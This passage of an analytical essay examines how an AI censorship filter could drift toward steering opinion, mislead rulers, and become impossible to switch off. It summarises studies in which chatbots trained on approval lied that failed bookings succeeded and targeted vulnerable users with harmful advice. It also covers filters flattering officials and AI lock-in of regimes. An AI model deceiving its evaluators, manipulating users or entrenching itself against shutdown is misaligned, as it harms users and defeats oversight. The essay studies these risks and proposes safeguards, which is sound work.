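B also leaves the ministry less informed than A does. Under A, people keep writing complaints, and the ministry can count the ones it removes because the filter has to identify each one first. It can't count the many complaints that people never write under B.

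### Whether short-sighted training prevents it

Scoring the filter only on the current period may not be enough. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed how that safeguard can fail. In one of their tests, a system chose between two moves in every round. One move lost it half a point immediately and earned it a full point in the next round. The researchers rewarded the system only for the current round, so it should never have chosen that move.

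Systems with ordinary training almost never learned to accept an immediate loss for a later benefit. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the systems often did learn to make this trade. This did not require planning, because the selection favoured copies that were already benefiting from their earlier actions.

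A ministry could make the same selection by hand. Suppose it runs 20 versions of its filter in 20 provinces and every quarter replaces the four worst with copies of the four best. Each version counts only today's complaints, but if one happens to demote hospital news, its province will be quieter by the end of the quarter, and the ministry will copy it. A classifier that learns only from fixed examples of forbidden posts has no incentive to make the public quieter, but officials could create that incentive by choosing between classifiers this way.

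Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing simulated users an article always increased their interest in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw used the service more. The researchers built in both effects, so the experiment tested only whether selection would increase the resulting drift. Selection made users' interests change faster and further, and made the mix of users change faster. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that predicted clicks with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that a more accurate filter could be more prone to the problem.

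A score can also mislead when the mix of users changes. If a third of the people who complain move to an encrypted app, visible complaints fall by about a third, even though no one has changed their mind.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated systems between copies of the environment, so that no system benefited from its own earlier effects. For the ministry, this would mean moving each filter to a different province every week. The method worked well in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

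### What long-term training did to simulated users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares a recommender that considered only the user's next choice with one trained for engagement over a longer period. The simulated users gradually adopted tastes they expected the recommender to satisfy. Some tastes also made users more predictable, and so easier to engage.

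Both recommenders pushed users' tastes toward one spot, but the long-term one did so more strongly. It scored 7.49 for engagement, compared with 5.71 for the short-sighted one. When the researchers judged the same choices by users' original tastes, the long-term recommender scored −0.08, compared with 1.99 for the short-sighted one. Users of the long-term recommender were enjoying material that would not have interested them at the start.

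This shows that a system can act on the incentive, but not how often that happens in practice. Carroll and colleagues say they chose the set-up so that a system would act on the incentive, and that systems in real settings may not.

They also tried penalising the long-term recommender for moving users too far from two reference points: their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random items. The researchers treat the second as an approximation of natural change. The penalty raised the score measured against original tastes to 6.21. Engagement fell by about 30%, to 5.28, though the researchers describe the loss as slight. A ministry might not accept such a loss on its own target. It would also struggle to find a fair reference point, because a random selection from an already censored network is one-sided.

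*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting both how fast a system influences opinion and how much it does so in total. Both limits are necessary. A filter that moved opinion by 0.3 points a month would satisfy a monthly limit of 0.5 points but exceed a total limit of 10 points in just under three years.

### Language models that learn from approval

The recommenders in these simulations chose among a few kinds of item. A language model can write its own messages, which gives it more ways to influence the people who score it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on approval and disapproval from users simulated by other language models.

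In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see what the tool had done. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded or talked users out of the trip. In another setting, it learned to agree with users' political opinions, however extreme. Such behaviour appeared after only a few rounds of training.

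The researchers then had most users in a therapy setting give sensible feedback. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful advice, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave them harmful advice while treating the others properly. A ministry that tested a filter on average citizens could therefore miss what it did to a small group.

Extra safety training did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the models' results on standard safety tests. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. With this filtering, the chatbot in the booking setting stopped lying but discouraged users from booking instead.

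These results came from simulated users, some of whom behaved unrealistically. Williams and colleagues cite one study with real people, by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on evaluators' approval learned to mislead those evaluators about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was unstable and harmful behaviour did not clearly increase. Policy B gains its advantage only over several periods, so the evidence supports the idea that a system will exploit its scorers, but not that it will gradually change them.

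Even so, the booking experiment is a fair model of a minister's position. He sees the filter's reports, approves of good news and can't watch every hospital. If his approval affects how the system develops, it could learn to produce reports that please him.

### When people and models learn from each other

A filter that keeps learning from people's posts is learning partly from its own earlier effects. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a similar loop between chatbots and their users. (This is a different Qiu from the one who tested DeepSeek.) In the model, people gather evidence about a question and tell an AI what they believe. The AI combines their beliefs and reports the result. Each person then treats that result as independent evidence, even though it already includes what they told the AI.

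In a model with n people, the AI gives weight a to each person's stated evidence, and each person gives weight b to the AI's. Each time confidence passes from people to the AI and back, it is multiplied by n × a × b. With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, this product is 1. With both weights at 0.2, it is 4, so borrowed confidence quadruples on each round trip while real evidence accumulates one observation at a time. Whenever the product is above 1, early errors dominate and the group settles on a false belief, even though nobody in the model lies and the AI has no aim of its own.

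A large country doesn't automatically exceed the limit, because people may give less weight to a source that represents millions of people. The model leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns independently of its users.

The researchers then had 100 copies of a small language model play ordinary people who consulted an AI authority about four contested topics, such as population decline. The authority took its views from the group. On every topic, opinions converged near one end of the scale.

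For evidence about real people, Qiu and colleagues examined a year of conversations by 167,062 users of a site that gave access to ChatGPT. The variety of users' ideas about morality, politics and religion fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. It turned downward at all three model updates they could test. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually and controlled for other differences, all six of their measures of variety fell after updates, but only two did so by a statistically significant amount. They call this early evidence, say they aren't certain why the drops occurred, and ask for randomised trials.

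Research from 2026 has added more theory and simulation than evidence about people. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found in a simple simulation that growing reliance on AI could push people and models into a state with less variety and poorer results. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) simulated belief changes among AI agents and warns against treating its results as evidence about human behaviour. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) calls the long-run effects of such feedback loops on people "genuinely unknown" and questions whether any group unaffected by AI still exists for comparison.

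### Whether rulers become puppets

Yuval Harari thinks an autocrat who relies on AI could lose power as well as accurate information. In an interview that Spotmedia published as *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he summarises an argument from his book *Nexus* (2024). Autocrats have usually had most to fear from subordinates, who could overthrow them or turn them into puppets, and a ruler who gives an AI too much power runs the same risk. In a democracy, an AI that manipulated the president would still face courts, legislators and the press, but in a centralised state it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual".

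According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Nexus*, the AI would gain this control by dominating the flow of information to the ruler, as courtiers have done. A national filter would be well placed to do this if it also reported on public opinion. A prime minister who reads every morning that the capital is close to revolt will probably extend the filter's powers, even if the report is false.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, give a different account of how rulers come to be misinformed. MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized* quotes them as saying that AI can undermine autocracies by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies". *Spirals of Delusion* answers a 2018 essay in which Harari argued that AI would favour dictatorships, so it isn't a reply to *Nexus*.

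According to Farrell, the problem begins with officials whose careers depend on the figures they report. Suppose a hospital director conceals deaths caused by delays. The ministry trains its filter on official statistics, so the filter treats posts about these deaths as false rumours and removes them. The next year's data contain fewer such posts, which seems to confirm the director's figures. Democracies have biased systems too, but in an authoritarian country fewer people can openly criticise the result and break this feedback loop.

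Both arguments predict misinformed rulers, but they differ on whether the system gains power from the ruler's mistakes. In Harari's account, the system could end up controlling the ruler. In the hospital example, the director keeps his job and the ruler stays misinformed, but the filter gains no further control over the country.

The account by Farrell and colleagues is better supported than Harari's comparison with ambitious subordinates. Eddie Yang's experiment on Weibo posts supports the part about poor data, and the rest relies on officials behaving in familiar ways. Still, Farrell describes the article's arguments as plausibility claims rather than findings. Harari's comparison is weaker because a filter, unlike an ambitious subordinate, may not want anything.

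A badly chosen target could partly fill that gap. If the ministry renews and expands whichever filter reports the best results, filters with flattering reports will spread. Their influence over the ruler would grow, and from the outside he would look much like Harari's puppet, even though nothing was trying to control him.

Rulers can also become misinformed without AI. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models a dictator whose repression makes losing power worse for him. He therefore promotes loyal people over competent ones and makes worse decisions. A filter could add to this problem, but a ruler's bad judgment is not by itself evidence that a filter caused it.

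China's tightly controlled internet doesn't seem to have convinced its leaders that the country is calm. PRIO reports that recorded incidents of dissent have kept rising as digital control has deepened, and that internal directives consistently list social stability as a top concern. Farrell points out that authoritarian governments also run confidential opinion polls and petition systems. A ruler with these sources is harder to mislead than one who relies on the filter alone.

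### Drift and scheming

An AI filter could mislead a government by drifting, that is, by pursuing a badly chosen target and producing a result nobody wanted. It could also scheme, hiding an aim of its own because its operators would object.

The evidence for drift is stronger, though most of it comes from simulations. Harari gives a real example of a badly chosen target. Facebook set its algorithms to increase the time people spent on the site, and in Myanmar, he says, they did this by promoting hateful conspiracy theories. Facebook's researchers estimated that autoplay started 53% of the videos people watched there. The conspiracy theories helped to fuel the violence against the Rohingya minority in 2016 and 2017. The case shows that a harmless-sounding target can have terrible effects. However, the algorithms could have met their target just by showing people what already held their attention,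 without making them more hateful.

Krueger, Carroll, Williams and their colleagues studied what systems do to earn rewards, but none of them tested whether a system would hide an aim of its own from its operators. The closest evidence is the private reasoning that Williams's team had a trained chatbot write before it answered. In that reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often showed a willingness to deceive. In rare cases, its stated motives were openly harmful. Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer.

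Targeting doesn't prove scheming either, since the chatbot that singled out 2% of users had learned to do so from rewards alone. A ministry that asked its filter why it was demoting hospital news would probably learn little, because training on rewards can also teach a model to give a respectable explanation.

A ministry that discovers drift can change the target and retrain the filter. But if the filter were scheming, it might meet the new target while still pursuing its old aim.

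### How to tell what is happening

Researchers could test for drift on a network of consenting volunteers. They would train one filter on fixed examples of forbidden posts, a second on each week's complaints and a third on a year's complaints. They would then question the volunteers outside the network about something with a known answer, such as local hospital waiting times. If volunteers under the third filter complained less and knew less, while their waiting times stayed the same, that would be strong evidence of the effect in Policy B. If all three groups were about equally well informed, the accidental version would look much less likely.

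To find out whether its filter is misleading it, a government needs information that hasn't passed through the filter. In the ten-period example, visible complaints under Policy B fall by 93%. If a confidential poll found that dissatisfaction with hospitals had fallen only from 40% to 38%, the ministry would know that its complaint count was nearly useless as a measure of dissatisfaction. Independent counts of protests could provide a similar check.

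Deciding between Harari's view and that of Farrell, Newman and Wallace would require records of many errors, probably from the archives of a government that had relied on such a system. Errors that mostly protected officials or confirmed the ruler's prejudices would support Farrell, Newman and Wallace. The evidence would favor Harari if the errors repeatedly led the ruler to give the system more authority, particularly when human advisers had warned against it.

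That pattern still wouldn't prove scheming, because a ministry that rewards flattering reports could produce it too. A better test would be to retrain the filter on a new target that lowers its score for steering opinion. A filter that had only drifted should gradually stop steering. If it continued despite the lower score, researchers would have to determine whether it had an aim of its own or a habit left over from earlier training, which should weaken with further retraining.

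## Whether a country could still switch the filter off

An engineer can switch off a filter in a few minutes. The scenario's last two claims are that the country comes to depend on the filter before anyone wants to remove it, and that the country then cannot go back. For both to be true, everyone with the authority to order the shutdown must fail to see the need for it, not want to act, or fear the consequences.

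### Three kinds of dependence

A country could become technically dependent on the filter because of its ordinary work. A filter that screens for politics will usually also stop fraud, malware and abuse, and that protection is probably why most people put up with it. If it blocks 50 million scam messages a day, and one in 100,000 would have cost someone their savings, 500 people would lose their savings on the first day without it, and the news would report some of their cases. The staff who once did this work by hand might also be gone. A ministry that had dismissed 3,500 reviewers and could train 100 new ones a month would need almost three years to replace them.

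A government can avoid most of this by switching off only the political part of the filter. The leaked Chinese dataset sorts material into 38 categories, and the operator of such a system could stop acting on a few of them. This is harder with a model that gives each message a single harmfulness score, because removing politics from the score means retraining the model. Officials may decide how easy a filter will be to remove when they buy it, without much thought.

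A country is politically dependent on a filter when its rulers keep it on because they fear what unfiltered speech would reveal. If the filter has hidden complaints about corruption for ten years, switching it off could show people who thought they were alone, within days, how many others agree with them. A ruler can't tell from the filtered network whether people are quiet because they have changed their minds or because they can't see that others agree, so he doesn't know whether switching the filter off would be safe. He can keep the filter and make concessions on other policies, as China's government did when it dropped its pandemic controls in 2022.

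In the case of dependence in judgement, the people who could switch off the filter rely on filtered information to decide whether they should. A legislator who suspects a problem asks her researcher to look into it. He finds few complaints online, asks a chatbot that follows the same rules as the filter, and reads an official summary of public opinion based on filtered posts. All three suggest that nothing is wrong, although nobody has lied to him. This matters most in the accidental version of the scenario, where the rulers would want to fix the filter if they knew what it was doing. But the legislator could also hold a hearing or visit a hospital, so she depends on the filter only if she and her colleagues have stopped doing such things.

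### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a general version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

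The dilemma arises only when people could not foresee a technology's harms and society has adjusted to the technology by the time they appear. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that groups form around a technology, have an interest in keeping it, and obstruct later attempts to control it. For a filter, these groups might include the contractors who maintain it, the platforms that have designed their products around it, and the officials whose failures it hides.

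The accidental version fits both conditions, but the deliberate version fits only the condition about adjustment, because people have known the harms of political censorship for centuries and can object as soon as a government proposes the filter. Even where the dilemma fully applies, it supports a weaker conclusion than the scenario's, because slow and difficult changes are still possible. For example, countries took lead out of petrol after building engines and refineries around it for half a century.

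Genus and Stirling complain that much of the writing on responsible innovation, which often cites Collingridge, neglects power. Power is the main difficulty with a national filter. Collingridge was concerned with societies that want to correct a mistake but find it expensive, whereas a government that uses a filter to stay in office may not consider the filter a mistake.

### Hidden opinions and sudden revolt

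A calm country can still overthrow its government without warning, as the economist Timur Kuran argued in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). In September 1977, a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he fled 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. In early 1917, Lenin told an audience that older men like him would not live to see Russia's great revolution.

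Kuran's explanation is that people hide their political opinions, which he calls preference falsification. When choosing a public position, they weigh its rewards and punishments against the discomfort of saying something they don't believe. The rewards for joining the opposition grow as more people join it. Imagine ten neighbours, one of whom will protest alone. The second and third will each join once two others are protesting, the fourth once three are, and so on. Only one person protests, and the other nine look loyal. If the second neighbour gets slightly angrier and becomes willing to join just one other person, all ten protest.

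Kuran considers several societies in which everyone publicly supports the government at first. He measures each one's "revolutionary potential" as the share of support the opposition could win minus the apparent share it needs to get started.

| Society | Apparent support the opposition must exceed | Support it then reaches | Revolutionary potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little private wish for change | No amount is enough | – | 0 |
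| More private wish for change | 50% | 80% | 0.3 |
| As above, and the opposition can reward its supporters better | 20% | 100% | 0.8 |

Whether people could overthrow the filter depends partly on whether it changes their private opinions. If it only hides dissent, the opposition's apparent support stays near zero, but the country could still have a potential of 0.8. A night when overloaded equipment let everything through might then be enough to start a revolt. A filter that changed private opinions would move the country toward the first row, where no apparent surge in opposition can start a revolution. The experiments on social media found shifts of only a few points, so hidden discontent is more likely than a mass change of opinion.

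Kuran's theory explains why revolutions surprise people better than it predicts which country will have the next one. He cites the economist Gordon Tullock's observation that horrendously inefficient regimes, such as those in Albania and North Korea, can survive indefinitely while their elites stay united. Albania's communists lost power three years after Kuran's article appeared, while North Korea's still rule. A revolt can also fail after it has spread. This happened in Iran in January 2026, during what Anastasopoulos and Lian describe as the largest protests there since 1979.

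Kuran gives influential people more weight than others, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. A filter could therefore protect a government by winning over the army and the civil service, even if it persuaded hardly anyone else.

### What permanent rule would require

In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers how such a government could last. He argues that the Soviet Union fell and Maoism ended in China because later leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Bad government did not end either system, in his view, since communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* similarly lists failed succession, along with war and resistance, among the usual ways such states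 have ended.

Caplan thinks new leaders softened mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can cut itself off from those countries, but it then stops learning from them and falls behind. To last, it needs a way to produce successors as committed as its current leaders, and preferably a world with no free countries.

He thinks better surveillance alone is unlikely to make totalitarian rule last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept its population afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the main threat to the regime was secret sceptics inside the party. By this reasoning, a filter that only controlled ordinary citizens would add little. It would matter more if it also shaped the opinions of future leaders, which it could do because today's junior officials read the same network. A precise filter could also ease the problem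 of isolation by letting in chemistry papers and keeping out comparisons of living standards, although officials who travelled abroad would still see how people live there.

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25% if it falls to one. These are personal judgments about world government, not about a filter in one country, but the 250-fold difference shows how much importance he places on having other countries to compare with.

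Caplan also notes that authoritarian regimes, which demand less of their citizens than totalitarian ones, have been quite durable. Many of them provide a reasonable standard of living, so contact with richer countries is only mildly demoralising. A government with a national filter could belong to this group and last for generations without solving any of the problems he describes.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would make it technically feasible for a regime to rule for much longer. Digital systems can store many copies of a detailed description of the regime's goals and compare the copies to correct errors. AI systems built to pursue those goals would not age, so the regime would have no succession problem. The three researchers think such an institution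 could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

Their argument is about what would be possible, not what is likely. It assumes AI that can run and defend a state, builders who can reliably give that AI the intended goals, and no rival strong enough to defeat it. A national filter provides none of these. A government with a filter also still depends on people's work, a dependence that Kulveit and colleagues expect more general automation to end. A filter might help a government stay in power until AI can run and defend the state, but the lock-in would then come from that AI.

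### A race between recognition and dependence

A country's chance of removing a filter in time depends on how quickly it comes to rely on it and how quickly someone recognises what the filter is doing. If this lock-in takes T years and discovery has a constant yearly rate r, the chance that lock-in comes first is exp(−rT). When lock-in takes eight years, that chance is about 53% at a yearly discovery rate of 8% and about 99% at a rate of 0.1%. These numbers are only illustrative, though the two discovery rates are close to what Grimes's lower estimate of leaks would give for 20,000 and 200 insiders.

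Discovery must also lead to action, which could take years or never happen.

| Years until lock-in | Yearly rate of discovery | After a discovery | Lock-in comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8% | Immediate action | 53% |
| 8 | 0.1% | Immediate action | 99% |
| 8 | 8% | Action takes three years | 67% |
| 8 | 8% | One discovery in four leads to action | 85% |
| 20 | 8% | Immediate action | 20% |
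| 20 | 0.1% | Immediate action | 98% |

Slowing the growth of dependence so that it takes 20 years instead of eight helps a great deal if discovery is fairly likely, but hardly at all if discovery is rare. A country that wants to remain able to switch its filter off therefore has to make the filter's effects visible as well as limit how much it relies on the filter.

A lost war or a ruler's death may give people a chance to remove a filter even after it has run for 40 years. The formula leaves this out because it treats lock-in as a date after which nothing can change. If such events removed 3% of the remaining filters each year, half would be gone within about 23 years, even if nobody ever discovered the filters' influence.

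### How governments have ended controls before

Mikhail Gorbachev loosened Soviet controls from the top. The Politburo made him leader in 1985, and the next year he began to promote glasnost, or openness, partly to pressure officials who resisted his economic reforms. His government stopped jamming the BBC in 1987 and other foreign stations by the end of 1988, and a 1990 press law abolished censorship. Caplan thinks the Politburo could have prevented the Soviet collapse by considering only hard-liners for leader. Russia brought controls back gradually, introducing a national blacklist of websites in 2012 and later adding its filtering boxes.

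On 13 January 2011, after weeks of protests, Tunisia's President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali promised to end internet censorship. Blocked sites opened that night, and he fled the next day. Kuran describes similar concessions by the Shah, who jailed some of his own former ministers too late for anyone to believe he had changed. Political filtering on the old scale has not returned to Tunisia, but a 2022 decree allows prison sentences for spreading false news online.

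Myanmar's controls ended without a revolution. President Thein Sein, a former general, took office in 2011 and wanted better relations with the West, which had imposed sanctions. His government unblocked foreign news sites that year, and even the head of the censorship office said press censorship should end. In August 2012, the government stopped requiring newspapers to submit articles to censors before publication. The army seized power in February 2021, blocked Facebook within days, and later used Geedge's equipment.

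Ethiopia unblocked more than 200 websites in June 2018. Years of protest had led the prime minister to resign, and his successor, Abiy Ahmed, who came from the same ruling coalition, wanted to show that he would govern differently. Within about a year, the government was shutting down the internet again. The Tigray region lost most of its communications for about two years during the war that began there in 2020. Ethiopia also became a customer of Geedge.

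As far as the public record shows, none of these leaders acted because he saw that the controls were subtly changing people's beliefs. Ben Ali was trying to save himself, and Abiy and Thein Sein were trying to establish new governments. Gorbachev came closest, because he believed secrecy hid the country's problems from its leaders as well as the public. In three of the four countries, a new leader from inside the old system was enough, which supports Caplan's emphasis on succession.

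The controls in these cases were mostly blunt and everyone knew about them, so the cases don't show that people would ignore subtle influence if they discovered it. The controls also ended in all of these cases, so they don't show how often that happens. China's Great Firewall, for example, stayed in place when Xi Jinping succeeded Hu Jintao.

A country that switches its controls off can also switch them back on. Kuran observes that revolutionary governments tend to repress people, including some who fought for the revolution, because their leaders remember how quickly support for the previous government collapsed. If a reformer turns off a filter but leaves it installed, the next ruler can restore it with much less time and money than it would take to build a new one.

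The best example of exposure leading directly to a reversal comes from surveillance in a democracy. In June 2013, Edward Snowden's documents revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress voted to end the programme two years later, and the collection stopped that November, with the same president in office throughout. Newspapers could print the evidence, and a federal appeals court ruled the programme illegal. The programme was also easier to end because hardly anyone depended on it. A government oversight board had found no case in which it made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A filter that stopped millions of scams a day would be harder to give up.

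### Beliefs that outlast the system

Switching off a filter doesn't restore the opinions people would have had without it. *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) compared East and West Germans in surveys from 1997 and 2002, years after communism had ended. East Germans were more likely to think the state should provide for people, for example when they were ill or unemployed. The difference was greatest among older people, who had lived under communism longest.

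The gap was also shrinking, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that it would disappear almost completely in 20 to 40 years. About a third of the convergence came from older people dying and younger ones growing up, and the rest from people changing their minds. If a filter's effect faded evenly over 30 years, a six-point shift would still be four points a decade after the filter was switched off.

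This is good evidence that political beliefs can outlast the system that formed them, because East Germans could by then say what they thought. It is weaker evidence about filters, because East Germany also had state schools, state employers and a secret police, while many of its citizens could watch West German television. A filter alone might have a smaller lasting effect.

*Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) isolated the influence of the school curriculum more precisely. China introduced new textbooks in different provinces in different years between 2004 and 2010, so the researchers could compare students who had used the old and new versions. In a survey of about 2,000 students at Peking University, those who had studied the new curriculum thought better of China's system of government and were more sceptical of free markets. The evidence on behaviour was mixed.

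The effect lasted beyond school, but the students still lived under the government that wrote the textbooks, so the study can't show what would happen after a change of system. Together with the German evidence, it suggests that a filter's influence could last for years or decades without being permanent. During that time, some voters might want the filter back.

### Keeping a filter reversible

Genus and Stirling list several of Collingridge's methods for controlling a technology, including keeping other options open and managing how entrenched it becomes. They add that a system of many small units leaves more choices than a few large ones that need specialised, expensive infrastructure. A country could apply this by keeping its fraud filter separate from any filter that handles news or opinion, and by using several suppliers, so that it could switch one off and leave the others running.

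If the law has an expiry date, someone has to defend the decision to continue the filter. But legislators can easily start renewing it out of habit. Britain passed a temporary anti-terrorism law in 1974 and kept renewing or replacing it for a quarter of a century, until a permanent law took over. An expiry date is more useful if renewal requires new evidence that the filter works, provided by people who don't run it.

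A government would depend less on the filter's technology if it kept human reviewers who could take over. At the wage of $10,000 a year assumed earlier, keeping 3,500 trained reviewers would cost $35 million a year, roughly half the lowest estimate for having a language model read a large country's messages. The reviewers would need real cases to keep their skills. Keeping them would also mean that more people knew what the filter was doing and could object or leak information about it.

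Outside audits make discovery more likely if the auditors can publish their results and a court or legislature can act on them. Otherwise, the government may learn from an audit that its filter works as intended and keep the report secret.

Regular trial shutdowns are the most direct test of whether a country depends on its filter. Each year, a ministry could switch off the political part of the filter for a month in one randomly chosen region, while leaving the fraud filter on. The trial would show whether staff could cope and whether unfiltered speech caused the trouble officials predicted. A month is probably too short to show how the filter has changed people's beliefs. But repeated trials would give officials practice at switching it off, and if a government kept cancelling them, the public would have reason to suspect that it could no longer switch the filter off.

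All these safeguards require a government willing to go without its filter. They could protect a democracy that introduces a filter to stop fraud and later elects someone who wants to use it for political ends, especially if courts enforce them. A ruler who wants the filter for political ends from the start has no reason to adopt the safeguards, and one who inherits them may try to repeal them.

### Counting the filters that end

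If countries become dependent on their filters, we would expect governments to remove old filters less often than new ones. Researchers could list every national filter, including those still running, and record each year whether the government had removed or greatly relaxed it. Suppose the records covered a combined 200 years of operation by filters less than five years old and another 200 by older ones. Twenty removals in the younger group and five in the older one would be strong evidence that removal gets harder with age, but a difference as small as twelve removals to eight could easily be chance.

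Even a large difference could mislead, because weak governments may lose their filters early, so that the older cases are mostly strong governments. The researchers would have to compare governments of similar strength and record who made each decision and why. If governments often removed filters after audits, without a change of leader, the claim that a country cannot switch the filter off would look much weaker.

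Dependence in judgement needs a different test. Researchers could run a filter on a network of consenting volunteers, divide them into groups, and give every group the same evidence that the filter was distorting what they read. Half the groups would receive the evidence only through the filtered network, and half at a meeting in person. After a year, each group would vote on whether to keep the filter. If the groups that had met in person usually voted to remove it and the others usually voted to keep it, that would show that a filter can influence people to keep it even when they are free to switch it off.
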